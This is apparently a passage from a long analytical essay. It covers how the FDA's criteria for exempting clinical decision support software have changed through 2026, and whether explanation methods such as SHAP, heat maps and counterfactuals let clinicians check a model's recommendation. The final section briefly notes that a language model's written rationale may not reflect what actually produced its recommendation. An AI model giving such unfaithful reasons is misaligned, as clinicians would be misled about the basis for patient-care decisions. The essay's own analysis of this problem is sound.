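The criterion does not mention accuracy, so a mediocre tool can meet it if users can review the basis for its recommendations. Congress did not treat validation alone as grounds for exemption. A tool that is right for 99 per cent of patients therefore fails if users cannot review that basis, although good validation may persuade the FDA to authorise it as a device. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do, so a tool might meet it even if most doctors never open the explanation.

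### How the FDA's reading changed

FDA guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. In practice, though, the agency's interpretation determines which products qualify, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes. That interpretation has changed several times.

The first draft, FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), set the strictest standard for review. The intended user had to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software, and the sources behind the recommendation had to be public. This came close to requiring that clinicians be able to check the output. It would also have excluded many machine-learning models, because they learn from patient records that hospitals do not publish, and the FDA considered that nobody could independently evaluate a recommendation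 based on non-public information.

Commenters criticised the draft as too strict, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). Others objected that it ignored the harm malfunctioning software could do to patients, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019).

The second draft, in September 2019, responded to both complaints. The FDA no longer required that users be able to reach the recommendation themselves or that the sources be public. Developers would instead describe the underlying data and the algorithm's logic or rationale in plain language. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains that a complex or proprietary algorithm could still qualify if the professional could independently confirm its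 output from the same inputs and basis. To account for harm, the FDA adopted the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's risk grid. It proposed not to enforce device rules for software that informs professionals about a non-serious condition, even if they could not review the basis. The later guidance has no such general allowance.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the first final version, gave much more weight to automation bias. The agency reasoned that a clinician shown a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than one shown a list of options, and that urgency makes the problem worse. It therefore concluded that software failed criterion 3 if it gave one specific output or directive, reported a patient's risk score for a disease, or supported time-critical decisions.

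On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance without first asking for comments. The agency still holds that software giving one specific output fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says such software can be non-device CDS. Covington more precisely says that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and is only choosing not to enforce it. The difference matters to a hospital or vendor because, according to DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026), the FDA can withdraw its discretion from a product or a whole category if it later decides that regulation is necessary.

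The revision also dropped the statement that risk scores fail criterion 3. The FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate now include one that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. The agency moved time-critical use from criterion 3 to criterion 4 but left some of the old wording in place, which an article in the National Law Review suggested was an oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with that wording deleted, the only change it lists for that version.

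### Time-critical use

Moving the rule made little practical difference, because software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails the test. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. It does not define "time-critical", but it gives examples of pairs of similar tools and would regulate only one tool in each pair.

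| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

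The FDA also considers software a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts appear to fit that description.

The FDA gives no figure for how long a clinician needs. The 24 hours in its example are the period in which the patient might have a cardiovascular event, not the time the clinician has to decide. Cooley, however, reads the guidance as covering recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours. Under that reading, much hospital prescribing would be time-critical, including the choice of antibiotic for a stable patient.

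### What developers should disclose

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure:

- **Purpose and users:** what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- **Development and validation:** the general approach, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for users to judge whether the data represent their own patients and where performance is untested or highly variable.
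- **This patient:** relevant facts about the individual, along with other knowns and unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The developer can put information on the software's purpose, inputs and validation in the labelling, but facts about the individual patient belong in the software's output, so good labelling alone is not enough. The FDA wants the background information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary, and says that developers may sometimes need to test usability to find out whether they have met the criterion.

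The January revision made the disclosure about the algorithm less demanding. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now asks for the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also asks developers to show the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload. National Law Review concludes that developers may have more ways to satisfy the criterion, after some had questioned whether sophisticated AI tools could provide the detail requested in 2022.

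### Two tools that fail only on review

The guidance ends with 32 examples of device software. Most count as devices because they analyse images or signals, give a specific output or support urgent decisions. Examples 31 and 32 fail only criterion 4, so they are the best evidence of what the FDA thinks a reviewable basis requires.

| | Example 31: follow-up after a mammogram | Example 32: treatment for depression |
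|---|---|---|
| Output | List of follow-up options | Prioritised list of authorised treatments |
| Source of the recommendations | Algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites | Outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies |
| Purpose, users and patients | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Time-critical | No | No |
| Inputs | Not adequately disclosed | Disclosed |
| Missing evidence | Whether the development and validation data were independent, and how cases varied by site, breast density, ethnicity and other factors | Full reports of the studies |
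| Missing for this patient | The key variables that influenced the recommendations | The studies that best match the patient, and considerations such as warnings and contraindications |

The mammography tool works from the radiologist's report instead of the image, so it does not fail criterion 1. Its developer tells users how many cases it was trained on and summarises how well it performed, based on later cancer detection. The FDA finds this insufficient, because a professional could not judge whether the results apply to their own patients or learn what influenced the recommendation for a particular patient. A doctor deciding whether to order a supplemental ultrasound could know that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases and still not know whether it had used this patient's breast density.

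The FDA's example implies that the mammography tool would pass if its developer supplied the missing information, but the FDA does not say so. If it would, a model whose weights nobody can interpret could meet criterion 4, provided that users could see its inputs, its validation and the variables that mattered most.

One of the examples that pass is similar to the depression tool. It ranks approved chemotherapy drugs, also by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient's diagnosis and demographics. It passes because it gives the professional the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, explains how the developer selected the studies and how the software ranked the drugs, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. It also shows warnings and contraindications. The two tools could rank treatments in the same way and be equally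 accurate, but only the chemotherapy tool lets doctors who doubt its ranking open the most relevant study and see whether its patients resemble their own patient.

### Versions A, B and C under the four criteria

The antibiotic recommender is invented, so these are predictions of how the FDA would probably apply its guidance.

| Criterion | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
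| 2. Information | Probably met | Probably met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations | Not met, on the FDA's reading | Not met, on the FDA's reading | Probably met |
| 4. Review | Not met | Uncertain | Probably met, with small additions |
| Likely status | Regulated device | Device, but perhaps one the FDA leaves alone | Non-device CDS |

The model behind versions A and B passes on inputs because it uses ordinary facts from the patient's record. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, and says that routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not amount to a pattern. A model that analysed hourly temperatures might fail, since one of the FDA's device examples fails for analysing hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. Version C also passes if it uses finished culture reports rather than raw laboratory signals.

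**Information.** A fact about a patient qualifies only if accepted medical sources support its relevance to the patient's care. Recent antibiotic use clearly qualifies. Something like the priest's visit in Deasy and colleagues' mortality model might not, and a doctor using version A could not tell whether a learned model had relied on such a fact.

One example in the FDA's guidance is very close to the recommender. The software "recommends a specific FDA-approved antibiotic agent" for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalisations and previous antibiotic exposure. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for this software, but it would remain a regulated device if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections.

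This does not settle the matter for versions A and B, because the FDA presents the example as a case where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Covington notes that the agency does not explain how developers should decide when only one is appropriate. The doctor treating the stable patient has two defensible options. If "Broad-spectrum: yes" means the hospital's guideline calls for the broad drug, perhaps only one is appropriate. If it means the bacterium probably resists the narrow drug, a doctor might still reasonably start with the narrow one and review the patient the next day. However, more than one antibiotic can often treat the same infection, so the FDA's example suggests that it may interpret "only one option" leniently.

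A vendor might try to avoid the problem by displaying "1. Broad-spectrum; 2. Narrow-spectrum", since the FDA accepts prioritised lists of options. When there are only two drugs, that list contains no more information than version A's verdict. The FDA might still see it as a directive, but the example shows that the number of options on the screen is a poor guide to whether a doctor can weigh them.

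Version C sets out the evidence for each drug, which resembles the FDA's accepted examples of matching a patient's information to guidelines. Arguably, it makes no recommendation. Software that only displays medical information has separate exemptions, and the FDA does not count it as CDS. Version C also sorts the evidence by option, so it does more than display information, but it would probably be exempt on either view.

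Version A fails the review test because its output gives the doctor no information about the patient. The enforcement policy covers only software that meets the other criteria, so it does not cover version A, however similar version A is to the FDA's antibiotic example.

Version B corrects the patient-level faults of the mammography tool by listing its inputs, flagging missing data and ranking the factors that affected the output. Its developer would still have to publish the validation details and say what "need" means. Even then, it is uncertain whether a clinician could review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA says that users will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Version B shows that last month's antibiotics mattered, but not why they should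 favour the broad drug. The ranking also may not reflect what actually produced the output. Covington says the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or novel data instead of "well-understood and accepted sources".

Version C lets the doctor read the guideline and the culture reports. To be safe, its developer should identify the version of the guideline, explain how the software selects and orders the evidence, and flag cultures that are missing from the record.

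All three versions would fail criterion 4 if the developer intended them for patients close to septic shock, because the doctor would have no time to review anything. The outcome is less clear if the developer intended a product for stable patients but a hospital uses it in a rushed emergency department. The statute refers to what the software is intended for, so the hospital's decision would not obviously change the product's status, but the doctor would still have too little time for the review on which the exemption depends.

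### Where the test and the ability to check come apart

Under Criterion 1, software that analyses a medical image is a device, however well it explains its output. This includes some of the software that is easiest to check, such as software that marks lesions on a scan for a radiologist to judge. The same applies to software that interprets heart tracings, genetic sequences or continuous glucose readings. The FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years. There is also a practical reason to treat them differently, since a clinician can rarely redo the signal processing behind a measurement. But the rule covers the lesion software too, so a tool's status as a device is not evidence that its output cannot be checked.

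If a tool fails the test, its developer has to meet the requirements for devices, which often include FDA clearance or approval before sale. Sheppard Mullin's *Adapting to FDA's Proposal for Diagnosis Support Software* explains that if no comparable device is on the market, the developer would have to submit a de novo request, the route for new types of device. Failing the test does not take a tool off the market or show that it is unsafe.

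Software regulated as a device can still be called "decision support". In its 2017 draft, the FDA defined CDS as software that met criteria 1 to 3, whether or not users could review the basis for its recommendations. In 2019, the FDA used the term "Device CDS" but did not count software that drives clinical management as CDS. In its current guidance, the agency again accepts that some CDS is a device. A vendor could therefore sell an opaque tool as FDA-cleared clinical decision support without misusing the agency's terms, even if clinicians could only follow or reject its output.

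The FDA does not review an exempt tool's accuracy before sale, so "non-device" status gives a hospital no assurance of quality. The agency does review authorised devices, though often without seeing evidence that patients do better with them.

A more basic difficulty is what "the basis" means. Most of the recommended disclosures describe the tool in general, and only the patient-specific information changes between cases. A doctor who had already read the general material would learn nothing more from it about the next patient.

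The FDA says that the development and validation of the algorithm form the basis for the software. Under one of two possible interpretations, reviewing the basis would largely mean judging whether the tool is reliable for patients of this kind. That is useful because a doctor can learn from validation results when to ignore the tool, as in the example of patients with catheters. But a doctor who follows an output because the tool did well in a study is relying primarily on the recommendation, which criterion 4 is supposed to prevent.

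On the other interpretation, the basis is whatever supports this recommendation for this patient. This fits the statute's purpose better, and the FDA's examples tend to support it. The agency faults the mammography tool partly for leaving out the key variables, and the depression tool for not identifying the studies that match the patient. But it has not said how much patient-specific information is enough. From its examples of the minimum, such as missing or corrupted values, a doctor could learn when to be suspicious of an output but not why the output was "yes".

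### Criticisms of the FDA's reading

Industry critics mostly argue that the FDA has added conditions that Congress did not write. FAH (2020), a federation of hospitals, said that the 2019 draft departed from the statute's wording and that over-regulation could deprive patients of the benefits of decision support. Critics of the 2022 guidance made the same complaint about its treatment of single recommendations and time-critical use. According to Covington, these critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee.

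The critics have a good case on single recommendations. The FDA appeared to put weight on the plural "recommendations" in criterion 3, but criterion 4 refers to "any of such recommendations", which suggests that Congress was thinking of them one at a time. The objection is weaker for time-critical use. The statute does not mention urgency, but it requires the developer to intend to enable independent review, and a developer can hardly intend this for a decision that leaves no time for it. The FDA therefore gave its rule on time-critical use a stronger statutory basis by moving it to criterion 4.

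Cooley also questions the FDA's evidence. It objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aeronautics paper, written before smartphones were common, and that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. One old paper from another field is weak support for a policy that affects so many products, but the time-critical rule does not depend on that paper. A doctor with two minutes cannot read a study that takes twenty, whether or not people tend to over-rely on computers. Because physicians often decide quickly, the rule covers many tools, but this does not show that they have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

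Others worry that the test discourages useful products. National Law Review reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who warned that developers might limit what their software does to avoid the cost of device regulation. The 2026 policy on single recommendations removes one such incentive, since developers no longer have to add poor alternatives to a sensible answer. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes Gottlieb's later proposal that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of either regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

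Another complaint is that the disclosures ask too much of busy clinicians. Sheppard Mullin argues that CDS is useful because it filters large amounts of data, that clinicians have no time to study the research for each patient, and that a citation to the guidelines the software identified should therefore be enough. This is reasonable for software that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can compare the advice with the text, but it does not help with a learned model that follows no guideline. The full reports are also useful even if doctors do not read them every time, as long as doctors can open the right one when a recommendation looks wrong.

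Critics concerned with safety object that criterion 4 depends on whether users can review a recommendation, not on how badly an error could harm the patient. King & Spalding observed that, for this reason, the 2017 draft largely departed from the risk-based approach of an earlier federal report on health software. The same complaint, made about malfunctioning software, led to the 2019 draft. A tool that recommends chemotherapy can be exempt if users can review its basis, while a tool for a minor condition may be a device because its basis is hidden.

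Defenders can reply that Congress chose this design and that a professional who reviews the basis guards against errors. The time-critical rule also keeps many dangerous uses under regulation, and the Secretary can withdraw the exemption from a harmful function. But the Secretary must first make a formal finding about that particular function, so the remedy is slow for patients already exposed to it. Professional review also works as a safeguard only if professionals detect errors, and the FDA asks developers to test usability only "in some cases".

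The FDA's 2022 warning about single outputs supports another safety objection to its 2026 policy on single recommendations. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias but omits that warning, and it cites no new evidence that single outputs are safer than the agency had thought. The best reply is that a list does not necessarily help. A doctor can accept the top item as uncritically as a single recommendation, and alternatives that no competent doctor would choose do not help the doctor evaluate it. DLA Piper also suggests that the FDA may expect stronger evidence from developers who present a single recommendation. But the developer first decides whether only one option is clinically appropriate, and a developer convinced that its model is right has an obvious reason to conclude that only one is.

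Exemption also means the FDA does not examine a developer's disclosures before the product goes on sale. A hospital may be the first outside party to find that the validation data came from a very different population. ONC's decision to eliminate its model cards adds to this concern, because the cards contained much of the same general information.

The FDA's current guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one possible approach, and its mammography example involves a trained algorithm, but it does not explain how an AI product could meet criterion 4. Covington therefore exaggerates slightly in criticising the guidance for its silence on AI. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices and draft advice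 on generative AI. The guidance on AI-enabled devices will apply to software that is already a device, so it may not resolve whether a list of inputs and ranked factors, like version B's, lets a clinician review the basis of a learned model's recommendation.

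## What explanations of the model let a clinician check

Version B ranks the factors that affected its output, with last month's antibiotics at the top. How much the doctor can learn from this ranking depends on how the software produced it. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. For others, developers can use a second method to explain the output afterwards. This post hoc explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, but it can be wrong even when the output is right.

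### Models simple enough to read

The simplest readable model is a point score. Suppose the hospital used a score that gives 3 points for a resistant culture in the past year, 2 for antibiotics in the past month and 1 for a urinary catheter, and recommends the broad-spectrum drug at 3 points or more. A patient with a catheter and no other recorded risk factor scores 1, so the tool recommends the narrow-spectrum drug. A doctor who knows that the patient took antibiotics abroad within the past month can see that the total omits them. Adding the 2 points brings the total to 3, which changes the recommendation to the broad-spectrum drug.

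Physicians have developed hundreds of scores like this, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Software can now learn them from past cases. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average error on past cases + λ × number of inputs that receive points.

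The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter score. In a similar method for learning lists of rules, λ = 0.01 means an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Developers can also round the weights of an ordinary regression, but Rudin says this tends to give less accurate scores.

Researchers are still trying to make point scores more accurate. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds them from decision rules, while *SHAPoint* (2025) trains a more complex model and then converts it into points. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that staff can work out such scores by hand at the bedside, so they can also check the software's arithmetic.

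A score with fewer inputs gives staff fewer chances to make typing errors. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict reoffending. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5 per cent for a score with five inputs. But a doctor reading the antibiotic score still cannot tell whether recent antibiotics should count for 2 points or 3, because that takes data on many patients.

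An additive model uses curves instead of points. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), trained one on pneumonia records to predict which patients would die. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom died. The model has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that the software learns and a person can inspect as a graph. The full model had 46 such terms and ten more for pairs of features.

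One graph showed that asthma lowered the risk of death, a pattern that a rule-based model had also learned in a 1990s project. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked. But the project's researchers wanted to predict who could safely stay out of hospital, and doctors relying on a model that treated asthma as protective might have sent home patients who needed admission. The researchers also had more accurate neural networks, which they could have corrected for asthma, but they rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

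With the additive model, Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw its curve. They also found that chest pain and chronic lung disease seemed to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. Caruana (2022) adds in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The graphs therefore help only a reader who knows what the model is for. Reviewing 56 graphs is a job for developers and specialists before the tool reaches a ward. A doctor there can then see how much each term added to an individual patient's score.

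### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth where the data consist of meaningful features, as medical records largely do. Caruana and colleagues' results support this. Their additive model reached an AUROC of 0.858 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque model they tested, and the two kinds of model tied at 0.78 in predicting readmission within 30 days. Rudin also reports that a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

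Rudin suggests that we should expect this because a limited dataset often allows many almost equally accurate models, and a large enough set of them probably includes one that a person can read. Blackman and Veerapen are right that the best readable model can never beat the best model overall, but if Rudin is right, the difference in accuracy may be too small to matter.

Sometimes the difference does matter. On one pneumonia dataset in the 1990s, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. Caruana and colleagues tested their additive model on a different dataset, where the gap had been about 0.02, so their result does not show that an additive model would have closed the larger gap. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) accept that simple models can match complex ones on a modest number of patient records, but expect them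 to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. Rudin's counterexample is a neural network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training. It is roughly as accurate as the opaque network it was built from, but the published demonstration identifies birds, a different task from reading X-rays.

Readable models also take more expertise to build, and a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes banning opaque models from high-stakes uses where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making vendors report how well a readable model performed. A hospital can already ask for that figure. If the vendor never tried a readable model, the hospital has no evidence that the opaque one is better.

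### Dividing a score among its inputs

The most common explanation tools in medical AI are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025). All three are mainly post hoc. Grad-CAM produces heat maps for images. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members.

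A small version of the antibiotic model shows how the Shapley calculation works. Suppose the model behind version B uses only two facts, recent antibiotics and kidney function. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and the screen shows "yes" at 50 or above.

| | Reduced kidney function | Normal kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics last month | 70 | 30 |
| No antibiotics last month | 10 | 10 |

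This patient has taken antibiotics and has reduced kidney function, so the score is 70. If the four combinations of these facts are equally common among past patients, the average score is 30. The calculation divides the 40-point difference between the two facts. It introduces them one at a time, in both possible orders, averaging over whichever fact it has not yet introduced.

| Order | Change from antibiotics | Change from kidney function |
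|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics first | 30 to 50: +20 | 50 to 70: +20 |
| Kidney function first | 40 to 70: +30 | 30 to 40: +10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +25 | +15 |

Version B would therefore list antibiotics first. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs, each value requires more than 500,000 such sets, so software usually approximates.

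The values divide up the score but don't show whether 70 was the right score. They must add up to 40, but the calculation doesn't refer to the bacterium. If the culture later shows that the narrow drug would have worked, the values will still be 25 and 15.

Attributions are also easy to misread. Suppose the doctor learns that the kidney result belongs to another patient and that this patient's kidneys are normal. Subtracting the kidney result's 15 points from the score of 70 leaves 55, which still means "yes", but the model gives a patient with recent antibiotics and normal kidneys a score of 30, which means "no". Because the Shapley values split an effect that the two facts produce together, the doctor has to correct the record and run the model again. The values also depend on what the patient is compared with. If the comparison were a patient with neither risk factor, whose score is 10,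 the values would be 40 and 20.

An attribution can still expose a wrong input, as it did here, because it shows the doctor which entries to check first. It can also show that the model relied on something odd, like the priest's visit in the mortality model, or gave little weight to a laboratory result that worries the doctor. It does not show what caused the patient's condition. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns that clinicians may mistake the causes of a model's output for causes in the real world. For the same reason, *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes these methods as having limited use for advising patients or judging whether a model makes medical sense.

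### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. One method blanks out a small patch, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes, then repeats across the whole image. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy* used this method on CT scans but recorded only the size of each change, so a bright patch could have raised or lowered the predicted risk. Grad-CAM instead uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a late layer of the network.

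When a model marks a lesion on a scan, the mark is itself an output that the radiologist can check. A heat map shows which parts of the image influenced an output such as "pneumonia", but not what the model detected there. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

Heat maps are best at exposing a model that relied on the wrong part of an image. Abgrall and colleagues describe work by DeGrave and colleagues, who used heat maps and other methods to show that some models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on how the patient was positioned or on the letter that marks the right side of the film. A radiologist who sees the colour centred on that letter has good reason to distrust the output.

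A map that highlights the right area is much weaker evidence that the output is correct. If it highlights a kidney, the model may still have responded to something else in those pixels. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, point out that people find such a map convincing because they assume the model used the area as they would. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but accept this point.

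The maps are also imprecise. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* found that all seven methods it tested were significantly worse than human experts at locating abnormalities. The best of the seven fell furthest behind the experts on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. Some practices already use heat maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 maps from a chest X-ray model and judged that 95 per cent at least partly matched the expected abnormality and that 9 per cent showed attention to artefacts. But the model had classified all of these images correctly, so the review cannot show whether a map would help anyone notice a wrong classification.

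### Similar patients and what-if questions

Some tools explain an output by showing past patients who resemble the current one. In principle this suits clinicians, who often reason from earlier cases. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, tested the idea with ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid. Their model predicted whether early-stage lung cancer would return and was right for 68 per cent of 200 test patients. Each oncologist saw mock screens for two patients and said aloud whatever came to mind. For the first patient, the researchers showed the risk score alone and then added the explanation, a few influential patients from the training data.

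Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood how it was meant to work. Some thought the software had compared their patient with only the two or three people on the screen, when it had learned from more than 1,000. Others saw a table of facts they already knew and wanted to know which ones raised the risk. Most were also dissatisfied with the score alone. One said that "only knowing the 61% is not enough", and another found the screen clearer once the past patients appeared.

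The Madrid study was small, all the participants worked in one department, and most answered in English although they normally worked in Spanish. It tested one design, and better labelling might have prevented some of the confusion. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) argues that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and its users, not a property of the model. The Madrid study supports this, because the developers had thought the examples were sufficient.

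One oncologist did use the explanation to question an output. The supposedly similar patient had had a different operation and different treatment, so the oncologist thought their predictions should differ. Examples can expose this kind of error, where a model treats patients as alike despite an important difference. But a separate method had picked the examples after the prediction, so the mismatch might have come from that method and not the model. Even a well-matched patient proves little, since two people with the same cancer can have different outcomes.

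Several of the oncologists wanted a calculator that let them change the patient's details and see how the score changed. A counterfactual explanation does something similar automatically, by finding a small change to the input that would reverse the output. In the two-fact model, the output would have been "no" if the patient had not taken antibiotics (a score of 10) or if the kidney function had been normal (30). The doctor can then see that one mistaken entry could have produced the "yes". *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) suggests that such contrasts might make it easier for a physician to agree or disagree with a model's reasoning.

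When several changes would reverse the output, the tool has to select which to show, and Rudin notes that the smallest change may differ from person to person. If the tool shows only the counterfactual about antibiotics, the doctor may never check the kidney result. Letting the doctor choose what to change avoids this problem. For example, the doctor could add the antibiotics taken abroad and see whether the output changes. Babic and colleagues recommend this kind of interaction instead of post hoc explanations, partly because users can see whether the model behaves sensibly as the inputs vary.

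A what-if score can be mistaken for a forecast of what treatment will do. One oncologist wanted to know whether early treatment would improve survival. A model trained to predict relapse generally cannot answer that, because doctors chose past patients' treatments for reasons that also affected their outcomes. In the unedited pneumonia model, removing asthma from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk of death, but this does not mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Cinà and colleagues write that an explanation has a causal interpretation only if the model is causal.

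### False reassurance and the reply to it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable or superficial for individual decisions. The reason, as Cinà and colleagues summarise it, is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on unsupported intuition.

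Babic and colleagues add that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. These explanations come from a second algorithm that cannot imitate the model perfectly, because a perfect imitation would replace the model. The second algorithm can also reach the same outputs by different means. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model could use race to predict the first model's outputs quite accurately. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

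Explanations can also be unstable. Babic and colleagues note that changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for. A plausible explanation can also make users too confident and, after a mistake, may misdirect an investigation. Babic and Cohen later argued in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (2023) that explainability should not be a legal or moral requirement while the methods have these faults.

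Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism of individual explanations applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Entries in a health record are meaningful, so if an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose, the clinician can look at the value and consider whether it should matter. They also argue that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial. Training can reduce misuse of explanations, they add, and misuse is no more a reason to abandon them than misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon significance tests.

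The reply is strongest when applied to developers, and the critics largely accept it there. Babic and colleagues agree that post hoc explanations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. A developer can try several explanation methods on thousands of patients and investigate recurring patterns, while a doctor has to act on a single output with one explanation of it.

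Glucose has a clear meaning to a doctor, but that does not show that the model relied on it as the explanation suggests. SHAP, for example, can combine values from different people into patients who could not exist, and the model's outputs for these patients may be meaningless. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use such cases to manipulate SHAP explanations, and recommend leaving these cases out of the calculation.

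Of the three parts of version B, only the ranking could be unfaithful to the model. The list of inputs and the warnings about missing data record what went into the model, so they can be accurate even if nobody understands how it works. A doctor can use the list to catch a real error, such as a wrong prescription, whatever its rank. But a doctor who accepts the "yes" because antibiotics rank first, as expected, may be reassured by an unfaithful ranking. Trials with clinicians are needed to find out which effect is larger.

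### Written rationales from language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, such as recommending the broad-spectrum drug "because the patient took antibiotics last month and grew a resistant organism last year". This reads like a colleague's explanation, but the model produced it as it produces all text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A rationale written after the recommendation cannot have influenced it, while one written before may have, though the model could also have reached the same answer without it. Some products might use a language model to write up the output of a separate prediction model, and the text could then include reasons that the prediction model never used.

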